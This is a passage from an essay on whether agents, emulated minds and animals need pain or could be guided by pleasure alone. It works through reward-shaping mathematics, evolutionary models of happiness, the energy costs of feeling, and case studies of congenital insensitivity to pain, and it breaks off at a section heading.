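Guidance therefore doesn't logically require punishment. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change the best policy either, so we can't tell from an agent's best behaviour how high or how intense its rewards are.

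### When the task can end

The proof assumes that the agent receives the constant at every step forever, whatever policy it follows. For example, suppose an agent with $\gamma = 0.9$ loses 1 point at every step and can finish its job on step two, which earns 10 points and ends the task. Finishing is worth $-1 + 0.9\times(-1+10) = 7.1$ and never finishing is worth $-1/(1-0.9) = -10$, so the agent finishes.

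Now suppose a designer, meaning to be kind, adds 3 points to the reward for every step. Finishing is then worth $2 + 0.9\times 12 = 12.8$, but loitering is worth $2/(1-0.9) = 20$. The agent loiters because each step now earns a positive reward, and finishing the job would end those rewards.

| Reward scheme | Finish on step two | Loiter forever | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 at every step | 7.1 | −10 | Finish |
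| 3 added to every step until the task ends | 12.8 | 20 | Loiter |
| 3 added to every step, and 3 per step forever after the task ends | 37.1 | 20 | Finish |

Giving the agent the 3 points forever after the end restores the original gap of 17.1. If the bonuses stop at the end, an agent that finishes after $T$ steps gives up future bonuses worth $c\gamma^T/(1-\gamma)$. That is $8.1c$ here, so any bonus above about 2.1 points makes the agent loiter.

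Lowering the baseline can cause the opposite fault. Suppose the agent can also quit on step one, and the designer subtracts 10 points from every step of the original task. Quitting is then worth −11 and finishing is worth −11.9, so the agent quits a task it would have finished under the original rewards.

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against calling such a change a uniform shift when a task can end, because the change may alter the incentive to end the task. *Advancing Safe Mechanical Ventilation Using Offline RL With Hybrid Actions* (2025) describes a practical case, a system that learns from medical records how to set patients' ventilators. Its designers wanted to reward ventilator-free days at every step, but rewards of this kind typically make an agent prefer longer episodes. Their scheme avoided the problem because the reward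 shrank to zero as an episode approached its maximum length.

An emulated worker might exist for one task and be deleted when it is done. If every moment feels wonderful and the worker cares about its own future feelings, it has a reason to work slowly. A rival whose moments feel slightly bad has a reason to finish. An employer comparing the two would see only that the second was faster, and might copy it for that reason. Even if emulations don't mind ending, as Hanson expects, they may still prefer another pleasant hour to none, and so have the same reason to work slowly.

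The happy worker's employer has several remedies, though. It could delete every copy after an hour, finished or not. All policies would then collect the bonus for the same length of time, so the constant would again make no difference. It could keep the worker running in comfort after the task is done, but then it would have to pay for the hardware. Or it could add a burst of joy on completion. In the example, an extra 27 points on the final step is worth as much as 3 points per step forever afterwards. A more patient agent, with $\gamma = 0.999$, would need 2,997 extra points, which might be more than a mind with a limited range of feeling could experience.

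### Paying for progress

Adding a constant to every reward is the simplest way to change the rewards without changing the best policy. Ng, Harada and Russell identified a much larger family of such changes in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999), while studying reward shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards to help an agent learn faster.

Shaping can teach an agent the wrong behaviour. *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on the work of Ng and colleagues, describes a simulated bicycle that has to reach a goal worth 100 points and loses 1 point for every move. To encourage it to reach the goal faster, the designer adds 3 points to each move towards the goal. Riding forward and back again now earns 2 points and then loses 1, so the bicycle can gain a point per round trip forever. The example is based on an experiment by Randløv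 and Alstrøm, who rewarded a learning agent for cycling towards a goal without penalising it for cycling away. The agent rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point.

The remedy is to take back the bonus when the agent loses ground. The designer gives each situation $s$ a score $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and adds to every move from $s$ to $s'$ the reward

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

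If each position is worth 3 points more than the one behind it, a forward move gains 3 points and a backward move loses 3. Without discounting, riding in circles therefore earns nothing extra. Ng and colleagues proved that any such scheme leaves the best policies unchanged. Shaping lowers the value of every action available in a situation by the same amount, $\Phi(s)$, so it can't change which action is best.

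With gradients of bliss, if progress feels good, losing ground must therefore feel correspondingly less good, or the agent will pursue the feeling of progress instead of actual progress. But the setback doesn't have to take the agent below zero. In an endless version of the task, a designer could add 5 points to every move, so that a forward move earned 7 points and a backward one earned 1.

Ng and colleagues' method allows a life of pure bliss, but it equally allows one in which perfect choices are neutral and all others are bad. Klassen notes that a designer who already knew the true value of every situation could use those values as the potentials, which would make learning easy. The best move would then bring a reward of exactly zero on average, and every mistake would bring less, so the agent would never expect a positive reward.

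### Learning with a high baseline

The proofs concern the best policy, which an agent has to discover before it can follow it. Adding a constant to every reward can slow that discovery even when it doesn't change which policy is best.

*Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) reports an experiment in which agents defended a small simulated computer network. The experimenters tried adding several different constants to the rewards. One version gave the agent 1.5 points when the network was safe and 0.5 when an attacker had compromised it, so the agent never received a negative reward. Another gave 0 and −1 for the same two states. The best policy was the same in every version, but the choice of constant greatly affected how well the agents learned.

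The main reason was the size of the agent's errors, not the sign of the reward. Adding a constant $c$ to every reward changes the value that the agent has to estimate by $c/(1-\gamma)$, which can be enormous. The resulting errors were so large that a mechanism for limiting the size of each update also scaled down the useful corrections. An agent that receives only penalties could have the same trouble.

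A simple remedy is to subtract the average reward before learning from it. *Reward Centering* (2024) shows that this can greatly improve learning in tasks that never end. In *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025), it raised the average performance of several standard methods in simulated physical tasks and Atari games. Without it, a high baseline could cause trouble. With $\gamma = 0.99$, adding 100 points to every reward raises every value by 10,000, and a learner that starts from zero could miss a difference of a few points between two actions.

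Negative numbers seem to be useful inside the learning process even when the rewards are not negative. In one basic method, an agent makes an action more likely in proportion to the reward that followed, so it learns nothing from an action that earned no reward. *Zero Collapse* (2026) tests subtracting a positive benchmark from the reward first, so that failures count as negative and can contribute to learning. This made performance much steadier at a low learning rate, but it didn't prevent failed runs at ten times that rate. It also mattered much less when the program adjusted the size of its own updates.

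Exploration depends on a similar comparison between reward and expectation. Suppose one lever gives 80 points, another gives 90, and an agent always picks the one it expects to give more. If it starts by expecting zero from both and tries the worse lever first, it gets more than it expected and never tries the other. If it starts by expecting 100 from both, the first lever gives less than expected, so it tries the second and finds the better one. An agent whose levers give −20 and −10 will also try both if it starts by expecting zero, because the first result is below that.

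If two competing agents both have neutral expectations, one with unpleasant feelings would explore better than a blissful one. Raising the blissful agent's expectations removes the difference. Competition would favour agents that could be disappointed, but a disappointing outcome could still be pleasant, such as a reward of 80 when the agent expected more.

### Why evolution would tie happiness to expectations

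Natural selection seems to have produced something like this in people, who get used to good fortune and compare themselves with their neighbours. To explain this, the economists Rayo and Becker (2007), in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, treat evolution as an employer who wants a forager to bring home as much fruit as possible. The employer can't tell her which tree to climb, because only she can see the trees, but can decide how happy each harvest will make her.

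If she could compare her prospects perfectly, she would choose the best plan whether her scale of happiness was high or low, which is Pearce's claim in another form. Her happiness would only have to vary with the harvest and never fall when she gathered more fruit.

Rayo and Becker then add two limits. Happiness has a maximum and a minimum because brains are finite, and the forager can't rank two plans if their expected happiness differs by less than some small threshold. Under both limits, the best design makes her as happy as possible if the harvest reaches what her best plan should yield on average, and as unhappy as possible if it falls short.

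The benchmark has to move when conditions change, or every plan will start to look equally good or equally bad. The best benchmark is yesterday's harvest if good luck tends to last, and it depends on the neighbours' harvests if they share the same weather. The forager soon gets used to success, and her average happiness stays the same however rich she becomes.

A moving benchmark can also discourage effort. A forager might hold back if she realises that a large harvest today will make tomorrow's look small. Rayo and Becker point out that this temptation disappears if her benchmark depends on what she could have gathered rather than what she gathered.

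The basic model does not require the minimum level of happiness to be painful. Rayo and Becker set the ends of the scale at 0 and 1 for convenience. A forager whose feelings ranged from +70 to +100, Pearce's invented range, would make the same choices as one whose feelings ranged from −20 to +10. In this model, natural selection favors making happiness relative, but it does not favor making the lower half of the range feel bad.

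The width of the range does matter when an agent can't notice small differences, which is a problem for Pearce's "narrow compass". Suppose the forager notices only differences of more than 1 point, and that one plan gives her a 56% chance of beating her benchmark and another 50%. If her range is 20 points wide, the plans differ by 1.2 points of expected happiness and she can tell which is better, but if it is 10 points wide, they differ by 0.6 points, which is too little for her to notice.

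A hedonic floor that cut off the bad half of human feeling would therefore make people worse at telling good plans from slightly better ones. Moving the whole range of feeling upward would avoid that loss, provided a brain or computer could produce the higher feelings without using too many resources.

### Dissatisfied agents in a simulated world

Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, tested whether habituation and comparison help an agent learn. Their agents lived on a grid of 49 squares divided by walls. One square held food worth 1 point per step. Others held poison that cost a point, or sinkholes that were hard to leave. The designer wanted each agent to collect as many of these points as possible, but could make it learn from a different, "subjective" reward:

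$$f = w_1 r + w_2\,(r-Q) + w_3\,(r-\rho).$$

Here $r$ is the actual reward, and $Q$ is the agent's current estimate of the long-run value of the action it took. The second term produces habituation, because a success brings less subjective reward once the agent expects it. The third compares the reward with an aspiration level $\rho$ that the designer chooses. Dubey and colleagues tried 1,330 combinations of the three weights, with many aspiration levels, in 100 versions of each environment. The table shows the average points collected by the best agent of each type.

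| Environment | Actual reward only | Habituation only | Comparison only | Habituation and comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food stays put, and the agent can stay with it (2,500 steps) | 1,322 | 1,447 | 2,097 | 2,067 |
| Agent moves to a random square after eating (12,500 steps) | 383 | 385 | 772 | 757 |
| Food moves every 1,250 steps (5,000 steps) | 840 | 1,483 | 2,669 | 2,846 |

Comparing rewards with an aspiration level helped because it made the agents explore. In the first environment, the best aspiration level was 0.9. An empty square gave no reward, which counted as a shortfall of 0.9, so the agent lowered its estimate of that square and went somewhere new. An agent that learned only from actual rewards had no reason to prefer a new square to one it had already found empty.

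After the food moved, the ordinary agent kept waiting at the old location because it had built up a high estimate of that location's value. Dissatisfied agents gave up sooner, and habituation made them give up sooner still.

Dubey and colleagues then treated subjective reward as a rough measure of happiness. The agents that collected the most points tended to be moderately unhappy. Those with very low aspirations were happy but performed badly. For example, an agent with an aspiration level of −0.1 would enjoy standing on empty squares and probably never find the food.

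More dissatisfaction sometimes made agents do worse. On a larger grid of 169 squares, where food was harder to find, some agents that relied on comparison alone took long detours around food, because eating it sent them back to squares they had learned to regard as very bad. Habituation prevented this by keeping their estimates of those squares from falling too far. Once an agent expected a square to be bad, getting nothing there counted as better than expected. In a simplified version of the grid, lowering the aspiration level by 10% halfway through life raised the average score from 132 to 145.

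These results give less support than they seem to for the view that competition favours discontent, because subtracting a fixed aspiration level from every reward only changes the baseline. In a life without a final step, that change can't alter the best policy, so any benefit must come from how the agent learns. All the agents in the grid started by expecting zero. An agent could get the same benefit from the original rewards if it started with higher expectations.

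In a simple example that Dubey and colleagues use to explain their results, the aspiration level is 0.95 and $\gamma$ is 0.99. The first empty square gives the dissatisfied agent a subjective reward of −0.95, and the agent lowers its estimate in proportion. An agent that receives the original rewards makes the same correction if all its estimates start at $0.95/(1-0.99) = 95$. The first empty square gives it a reward of 0, so its error is $0 + 0.99\times 95 - 95 = -0.95$. Every later correction is also the same. Dubey and colleagues report that they could not reduce comparison to high starting estimates, but the two calculations are equivalent for a fixed aspiration level and this starting value.

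The second agent receives a negative reward only when it steps on poison, and adding a constant to its rewards while raising its expectations to match would remove even that. So the simulations show that the agents benefit from finding that things are worse than they expected, not that successful agents need negative rewards.

In another set of simulations, something closer to curiosity worked better than disappointment. Agents chose repeatedly among ten options with uncertain payoffs. Over 5,000 choices, the ordinary agent scored 4,384 on average, an agent with a fixed aspiration level scored 4,649, and an agent whose aspirations rose on a well-chosen schedule scored 4,796. A standard method with no aspiration level scored highest, at 4,876. It gave each option a bonus for being unfamiliar, which shrank as the agent tried that option more often.

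But when the payoffs suddenly changed halfway through, the dissatisfied agents beat that method, which assumes a stable world. When the payoffs changed constantly, the best agent scored 34,609, against 32,220 for the ordinary agent, but its aspirations rose at every step and its subjective reward kept falling. Dubey and colleagues compare this to wanting without liking. When the ten options were almost equally good, comparison lowered the agents' subjective reward without improving their choices.

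Habituation creates a different difficulty for engineered happiness. Suppose a designer adds a constant bonus to the subjective reward of an agent that habituates. Its expectations rise, and habituation then subtracts part of the increase. In the long run, the share of the bonus that remains is

$$\frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma+w_2}.$$

The best agent in the moving-food environment had $w_2 = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, so only an eleventh of any bonus would last. A 3-point bonus would eventually be worth about 0.27 points. To keep such an agent happy, the designer would have to add the bonus in a way that habituation couldn't reduce.

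Dubey and colleagues warn against applying their results too directly to people. Their agents were simple, could not control their own happiness and had no separate mechanisms for wanting and liking.

### Where feeling crosses from good to bad

No theorem about rewards says which number corresponds to a neutral feeling. There are several candidates, and they have very different consequences for a population of happy agents:

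- The zero in the program. A designer could then abolish an agent's suffering by adding a large enough constant. This would be wonderfully easy, but it is hard to believe that a choice of units, which need not affect behaviour at all, could decide whether a mind is in agony.
- The level the agent expects. Dubey and colleagues mention research that models mood as a moving average of errors in predicting reward. Once an agent has learned to expect a higher baseline, those errors are the same as before, so its mood would be no better. Every unexpected setback would still feel bad.
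- The point at which the agent would as soon stop as continue. The loitering example shows that this point can affect behaviour. But it measures how much the agent wants to continue, and Armstrong's objection to Hanson was that selection could strengthen that desire without making life more enjoyable.
- A resting level that is cheapest for the body or hardware to maintain. In an appendix, Rayo and Becker suppose that departures from such a level are costly. The best design then puts happiness above it after good results and below it after bad ones. If the resting level feels neutral, the bad results hurt.

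The second candidate is the most worrying for Pearce, because disappointment is so useful to a learner. He can reply that an experience can fall short of expectations without feeling bad. Someone who hopes for a superb meal and gets a very good one may be disappointed while still enjoying it. If this is generally true, a drop from +100 to +70 could lead a happy agent to look for something better while it still felt fine.

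But the drop itself may hurt. An agent that had never felt anything below +70 might experience +70 as a new kind of suffering, while its designer's records would show that the floor had held. Its behaviour wouldn't reveal whether it was suffering either, since it would abandon the disappointing option whether or not the drop hurt. Unusually cheerful people are better evidence than any simulated agent because they can say whether their disappointments hurt, although they have human brains and no engineered floor.

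## Whether pain is cheaper than pleasure

In principle, an agent can be guided by differences in pleasure alone, yet natural selection gave animals bad feelings too. In *Towards Welfare Biology* (1995), the economist Yew-Kwang Ng (not the Ng who worked on reward shaping) asked why. People enjoy eating and suffer when they starve, but they would also look for food if starving were merely much less enjoyable than eating. Ng's answer is that feelings use up resources, and that pleasure and pain together can motivate the same behavior with fewer resources than pleasure alone.

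He assumes that enjoyment and suffering both take energy and tissue to produce, and that each extra unit of either takes more than the last. He also assumes that suffering takes nearly as much as enjoyment, and perhaps more, so his argument doesn't need pain to take less than pleasure. Suppose the resources a feeling uses equal the square of its intensity. An animal eats on half its days and starves on the other half, and it needs a gap of 10 points between the two feelings to motivate it to eat. If eating feels like +10 and starving like 0, one day of each uses 100 units. If eating feels like +5 and starving like −5, each day uses 25 units, so the two days together use 50, half as much for the same incentive.

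If feelings use up resources, animals should also feel neutral when nothing important is happening. Ng thinks people do, but the surveys Bostrom cites suggest people on average feel somewhat better than neutral. Mild contentment may take few resources, or it may be useful enough to justify the resources it takes.

### More suffering than enjoyment?

Ng went on to argue that total suffering in nature exceeds total enjoyment, a claim he called the Buddhist Premise. Most animals have far more young than can survive. In his model, $n$ animals fail and suffer for each one that succeeds and enjoys itself, and natural selection makes the gap between success and failure as wide as it can for a given total cost. Let $C_E$ be the cost of a successful animal's enjoyment $E$, and $C_S$ the cost of a failed animal's suffering $S$. The total cost is $C_E + nC_S$, and the gap is widest when

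$$S'(C_S) = n\,E'(C_E).$$

Here $E'$ and $S'$ are the extra enjoyment and suffering that a small increase in resources would produce. Because failures are $n$ times as common as successes, making every failure feel worse takes a lot of resources, so each failure causes less suffering than a success causes enjoyment. Ng used a diagram to argue that total suffering would still exceed total enjoyment because there are so many more failures.

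Twenty-four years later, Ng helped correct the argument in *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom?* (Groff and Ng, 2019). The paper shows that the balance between suffering and enjoyment depends on how quickly returns diminish as more resources are used. The table shows three cases in which ten animals fail for each one that succeeds.

| Feeling produced by spending $C$ | Cost of a feeling of strength $f$ | Enjoyment of one success, compared with the suffering of one failure | Overall balance |
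|---|---|---|---|
| $C^{1/3}$ | $f^3$ | 3.2 times as strong | 3.2 times as much suffering as enjoyment |
| $C^{1/2}$ | $f^2$ | 10 times as strong | Equal |
| $C^{3/4}$ | $f^{4/3}$ | 1,000 times as strong | 100 times as much enjoyment as suffering |

Ng's original assumptions allow all three cases, and Groff and Ng give the last as their counterexample. Suffering is certain to predominate only under a stricter condition, that returns still diminish after squaring the feeling. Groff and Ng know of no direct research on the resources that feelings require, so they conclude that the theory doesn't settle whether suffering or pleasure predominates. The correction doesn't undermine Ng's explanation of why animals have both kinds of feeling, since successes feel good and failures feel bad in every row of the table.

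Groff and Ng also try a logarithmic curve, by analogy with perception, where people can tell a 10-centimetre line from an 11-centimetre one about as easily as a 100-centimetre line from a 110-centimetre one. On this curve, the balance depends on each animal's budget for feeling. With ten failures per success and a budget of 1 unit, their formula gives 2.4 units of enjoyment for every 0.95 units of suffering. With a budget of 10 units, it gives 4.1 for every 18. They suggest that a larger budget might correspond to more intense experience. If so, giving future minds a wider range of feeling could shift the balance towards suffering wherever failure was common.

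*Don’t overupdate on evolutionary cost-balancing arguments* quotes a comment in which Groff himself says that such arguments deserve little weight. The essay disputes the idea that suffering becomes milder when it is common and hard to avoid. Hunger can't fade, because an animal that got used to it would stop looking for food. We also shouldn't expect baby sea turtles to feel little pain just because predators soon eat most of them. The survivors may need their limbs for another 50 to 80 years, and pain teaches them to avoid injury. An adult mayfly benefits much less from learning this because it lives for only a day or two.

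Like a mayfly, an emulation that exists for only an hour of work has little time to benefit from anything it might learn from pain. Anxiety could still keep its attention on the task, though.

### The price of a hedonic floor

A competitor has to care about the extra cost of never using pain, but it has no reason to care whether its agents enjoy life on balance. To see where that cost could come from, suppose a robot collects litter every day and brings home 10, 11 or 13 pieces, each equally often. To keep it motivated, its owner has to make it feel one unit better for every extra piece. Each unit of pleasure or pain costs the owner 1 credit, and the owner can set the neutral point wherever it is cheapest.

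Suppose the robot has one day of each kind. Giving it one unit of pleasure per piece would cost 34 credits. If 10 pieces feels neutral, the signals are 0, +1 and +3, and the cost falls to 4. If 11 pieces feels neutral, the signals are −1, 0 and +2, and the cost falls to 3. The owner can't do better, because 11 is the median. Raising the neutral point to 12 would add one credit of pain on each of two days and save one credit of pleasure on the third.

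The robot's average feeling is then +1/3, so its life is slightly good. An owner who refused to use pain would pay 4 credits instead of 3. But if the robot brings home 10, 12 or 13 pieces, the cheapest signals are −2, 0 and +1. Its average feeling is then −1/3, and avoiding pain raises the cost from 3 credits to 5. In this version of the model, whether the robot is happy overall depends on whether its occasional extreme results are good or bad.

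The results change if the resources a feeling uses grow with the square of its strength. The neutral point that uses the fewest resources is then the mean, so good and bad feelings cancel out exactly, as in the middle row of the earlier table.

| Pieces collected | Cost of a feeling | Cheapest signals | Average feeling | Lowest cost | Lowest cost without pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 11, 13 | Its strength | −1, 0, +2 | +1/3 | 3 | 4 |
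| 10, 12, 13 | Its strength | −2, 0, +1 | −1/3 | 3 | 5 |
| 10, 11, 13 | Its strength squared | −1.33, −0.33, +1.67 | 0 | 4.67 | 10 |
| 10, 12, 13 | Its strength squared | −1.67, +0.33, +1.33 | 0 | 4.67 | 13 |

A floor at neutral is also lower than the one Pearce hopes for. If the robot's feelings started at +70, its three days would cost 214 credits even if each unit cost only 1 credit.

The floor adds a cost in this model only because stronger feelings cost more. If a feeling of +3 cost no more than a feeling of 0, the owner could meet the floor by raising every signal at no extra cost. The floor could also add no cost if the cheapest state to maintain felt mildly good, because a small setback could then make the robot feel less good without taking it below neutral.

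How often things go wrong can matter more than how much each unit of pain or pleasure costs. Suppose an inspector makes a serious mistake on one day in a hundred, and the employer wants a 10-unit difference in feeling between good days and bad ones. If each unit costs 1 credit, making the mistakes painful costs 10 credits per hundred days, while making the other 99 days pleasant costs 990. Pain would have to cost more than 99 times as much per unit as pleasure before the employer saved money by avoiding it.

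Suppose a researcher makes a discovery on one day in a hundred. Over those hundred days, rewarding the discovery takes 10 credits, while punishing the other 99 days takes 990. An employer trying to save credits would therefore use pain to prevent rare mistakes and pleasure to encourage rare successes. Pain saves less when false alarms also hurt, as Nesse's smoke-detector principle implies they often would, because the employer then has to inflict it more often.

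The model also leaves out the resources needed to prevent suffering that serves no purpose. *Don't overupdate on evolutionary cost-balancing arguments* gives the examples of pain from arthritis in old animals and pain from internal parasites that the host can do nothing about. Such pain persists partly because protecting an animal from it would reduce the animal's fitness more than the pain does. A designer could avoid some inherited faults, such as those of the human spine, which evolved from the spines of four-legged ancestors. But a true hedonic floor would still need safeguards that worked when the mind was damaged, and a competitor could save money by leaving them out.

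Pain might also save time by teaching a lesson in fewer attempts than pleasure does. Reducing Suffering's *Why organisms feel both suffering and happiness* cites early experiments in which rats choosing between two options learned faster from punishment alone than from reward alone, and people given simple sorting tasks learned more from being told they were wrong than from being told they were right. One explanation is that an error shows that the learner's rule is wrong and the other option was right, whereas a success may be luck. The paper also cites a study that found no difference when people had to choose between four categories.

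If that explanation is right, a learner would learn as much from a red cross beside a wrong answer as from an electric shock. But Reducing Suffering also cites a report that bees learn faster when experimenters punish wrong choices as well as rewarding right ones.

### Pleasure and pain per joule

In *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, a 2012 blog post, Carl Shulman imagined using the best possible technology to build "hedonium", hardware that produces as much pleasure as possible from each joule of energy, and "dolorium", which does the same for pain. By default, he expected the two to be equally efficient, by symmetry. He thought the symmetry held up when he considered the choices agents make and the amount of neural machinery involved.

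Knutsson (2017) replies that it is unclear what Shulman is comparing. We can't say whether a joule produces more units of fear or of pride until we define the units. One proposal is to count the smallest differences in feeling that a mind can notice. By that measure, a machine that noticed huge numbers of tiny differences could score very high without seeming to suffer very much.

Knutsson also points out that efficiency is different from intensity. The hardware that produced the most pleasure per joule might produce it as a vast number of faint experiences, which would not help a designer who needed one strong incentive. Shulman's comparison also leaves out the resources needed to develop the hardware, and dolorium might be easier to make than hedonium.

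In his essay for the Center for Reducing Suffering, Vinding questions the assumption that pleasure and suffering are symmetrical. On some views, going back to Epicurus, nothing feels better than being completely undisturbed. If so, pleasure has a limit that suffering lacks, and it makes little sense to look for a pleasure as intense as the worst pain.

Pleasure and pain don't seem to be symmetrical in the brain either. Shriver's *The Asymmetrical Contributions of Pleasure and Pain To Animal Welfare* describes evidence that they depend on different structures. Damage to the ventral pallidum can leave people unable to feel pleasure, while patients with damage to part of the anterior cingulate cortex say they still feel pain but it no longer bothers them. Shulman could answer that his ideal hardware needn't resemble a brain. But emulations would resemble one, and they would inherit any difference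 in the resources the brain needs to produce pleasure and pain.

Even if pain and pleasure could be produced equally efficiently, we could not infer which feelings competing agents would have. A unit of pain costs the litter robot's owner the same as a unit of pleasure, yet the cheapest design uses both. An employer wants work, and a block of hedonium does none, however efficiently it produces pleasure. Equal efficiency would matter more to someone who wanted to create as much happiness as possible for its own sake. Competition would also begin long before anyone reached the limits of technology, so the early winners would be the agents that did best on the hardware available.

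### What a strong feeling costs a brain

Ng's evidence that feeling uses a lot of energy is mostly evidence that the brain does. The human brain makes up 2% of the body's mass and uses about 20% of its resting energy, but most of that energy supports activity that goes on whatever the person is doing, according to *Neuroscience of Behavior*. *Rest to Promote Learning* puts the brain's energy use during a task at only about 5% above its level at rest. If a strong feeling increased the brain's energy use by the same proportion, the extra energy would be about 1% of what the body uses at rest.

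Saving 1% of an agent's energy might matter under fierce competition, but nobody has shown that feelings use that much. Researchers still disagree about whether hard thinking uses extra energy. *An Integrated Perspective of Effort and Perception of Effort* describes studies in which blood sugar stayed stable during mental work, and others in which animals used up glucose in particular parts of the brain.

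Brain scans of people in pain don't clearly show whether pain uses less energy than pleasure. *The central neurometabolic fingerprint of persistent spinal pain syndrome type 2* reports on patients who were about to receive spinal cord stimulators for chronic pain. Patients in more pain used more glucose in three brain regions, with correlations of about 0.6. But as a group, the patients had unusually low metabolism in those three regions and unusually high metabolism in several others. The scans measured each region relative to a reference, so they don't show whether intense pain raises the brain's total energy use.

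Experiments on pleasure suggest that a large change in feeling might need very little brain tissue. *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* describes a site of about one cubic millimetre in the rat brain where opioid stimulation tripled the rats' signs of liking sugar, such as licking their lips. Berridge describes the brain's circuit for liking as small and fragile, and the one for wanting as larger and more robust. If larger circuits use more energy, motivating an animal may take more energy than pleasing it. But the effects of the stimulation could spread to other parts of the brain, and a tripling of these signs doesn't prove that the rats felt three times as much pleasure.

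More pleasure doesn't necessarily require more nerve activity. *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle* reports another small site where several drugs increase signs of liking. One of them, muscimol, reduces neurons' activity. Shriver notes that brain imaging can't distinguish activity that excites other neurons from activity that inhibits them, so a bright area on a scan is a poor measure of how strongly someone feels.

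Groff and Ng suggest that strong feelings could have harmful side effects or distract an animal from other things, and these drawbacks may matter more than the energy the feelings use. Such effects are plausible for both agony and ecstasy. A person with a severe toothache does little useful work, and the extra glucose the pain uses is probably not the reason.

### What it might cost a computer

Reducing Suffering offers an explanation of why brains might use separate systems for pleasure and pain. A neuron can't fire at a negative rate, so if one group of neurons represented the whole range of feeling, firing faster for pleasure and slower for pain, it would have to fire at a moderate rate even when the feeling was neutral. Separate groups for pleasure and pain could stay quiet until something pleasant or painful happened.

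Suppose an animal has seven neutral moments, one moment of pleasure at +10 and two of pain at −10. A single group of neurons that fires 10 times for neutral, 20 for the greatest pleasure and not at all for the worst pain would fire 90 times. Two separate groups, one for pleasure and one for pain, would fire only 30 times, because neither fires in neutral moments. If an engineer then raised every feeling by 10 points to get rid of the pain, the pleasure group would have to fire 90 times, as many as the single group.

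An ordinary computer program doesn't have this problem. It can store a reward as a 64-bit number, which takes the same space whether the reward is 0, −1,000 or +1,000, so raising every reward would take essentially no extra storage. An emulation's power use might not depend on the reward either, if its software updated every simulated neuron at every step, whether or not the neuron fired. If the hardware used power only when a neuron fired, staying near neutral would save energy, as it does in the brain.

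None of this shows how much processing a feeling would take in a computer, because the size of a stored number may have nothing to do with how intensely the computer feels, if it feels at all. Perhaps a feeling is intense when it takes up a large share of a mind's processing. Stronger feelings would then leave less processing for work, even if the stored number took up no more space. An agent in constant bliss would lose that processing all the time, while one that suffered only in emergencies would lose it rarely.

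## What human pain insensitivity and temperament show

Nobody can yet measure how much of a computer's resources a feeling would use. However, some people have lived for decades without pain, and at least one of them also has almost no anxiety. Their histories are the closest thing we have to an experiment on whether suffering protects people. But there are few such people, and most of them can neither feel pain nor detect damage to their bodies.

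### Growing up without pain

The best-understood cases involve *SCN9A*, a gene for one of the sodium channels in pain-sensing nerve cells. These channels are pores that let sodium into a cell when it fires. A child with two broken copies feels no pain from birth. Such children often have no sense of smell, but they have normal intelligence and can feel a light touch.

*Congenital Insensitivity to Pain* (Cox, Sheynin and colleagues, 2010) describes four children with the condition. Three were girls aged 15, 5 and 3 from one Bedouin family in Israel. They had burned themselves, broken bones and lost toes with little distress. They had also bitten off the tips of their tongues and pulled out their own teeth. One girl's broken shoulder was found only because it swelled, and another's broken shin only because she limped. The fourth child, from Britain, began biting and injuring her fingers when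 she was teething, and it didn't seem to bother her. When she broke a bone in her foot at four, she reacted so little that doctors mistook the redness for a skin infection, and nobody X-rayed the foot for weeks.

By five, the British girl had stopped biting her fingers because adults had taught her and reasoned with her. The sight of blood also upset her. Blood, swelling and a limp can warn of injury without pain, and some patients seem to learn to get by with these signs. *Neuropathic pain in a patient with congenital insensitivity to pain* describes a 37-year-old woman who had burned herself, broken bones and damaged her eyes and tongue as a child, but had no other medical history of note until she gave birth. Reasoning can apparently provide some of the protection that pain normally does, at least for someone who survives childhood and has good medical care.

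Some people who can't feel pain don't learn to avoid danger in time. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, an essay comparing pain with other kinds of corrective feedback, quotes the story of a boy in northern Pakistan who walked on burning coals and stabbed himself with knives to entertain crowds. The scientist Geoff Woods looked for him and learned from his family that he had died after jumping off a roof as a stunt. Woods then studied related families from the boy's clan.

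Stories like this don't give a death rate. A case study also called *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain* associates one form of the condition with shorter lives, but people with that form also can't sweat. Cox and colleagues note that these people have unexplained fevers in early childhood and, unlike the children with *SCN9A* mutations, don't develop normally mentally. So we can't blame their early deaths on the lack of pain alone.

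Pain also prevents slower damage that nobody would think to warn a child about. The essay quotes the pain researchers Ronald Melzack and Patrick Wall on a woman they call Miss C., who felt no pain and had serious damage to her knees, hip and spine. Her surgeon thought this happened because she didn't shift her weight when standing or turn over in her sleep. A child can learn not to bite her fingers, but nobody can remember to shift their weight every few minutes for sixty years. But most people shift their weight without noticing any discomfort, and they turn over while asleep. Some of the protection that Miss C. lacked may therefore involve little or no suffering in other people.

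The essay also mentions the Marsili family, who feel pain only briefly because of a mutation. They break bones and have many scars, but they avoid the worst injuries of people who feel no pain. That suggests people could feel pain for much less time and still keep some of its protection.

The injuries of people with *SCN9A* mutations show that humans need some kind of damage signal. These people's nerves never send that signal, so their injuries don't show whether a painless one would work.

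Losing ordinary pain doesn't create a hedonic floor either. The 37-year-old woman had never felt pain from an injury, but after giving birth she developed the kind of pain that comes from damaged nerves.

### When the signal arrives but doesn't hurt

A patient of the surgeon Paul Brand provides a better test of a painless warning. The essay quotes his account of the girl, whom he called Tanya. Her nerves did send signals when she burned herself or bit a finger, but she felt only a tingle, which she rather enjoyed. As a toddler, she bit off the tip of a finger and painted with the blood. She learned to get her way by raising a finger to her teeth and pretending to bite. By age 11, she had lost both legs and most of her fingers.

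Tanya had information about her injuries but no reason to act on it. Brand also met an Indian woman whose surgeons had treated her pain with a lobotomy. She told him the pain was still agonising but she didn't mind it. So a person can call a sensation agonising and have little motive to stop it.

Tanya's case shows that a signal doesn't protect anyone unless it comes with a motive to avoid injury. Pearce's gradients of bliss are supposed to supply that motive, because injury would reliably take away pleasure, though it would never feel bad. Tanya's burns gave her no such motive, since they were, if anything, slightly more enjoyable than nothing happening. No patient in this literature has the arrangement Pearce proposes.

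### Brand's gloves and socks

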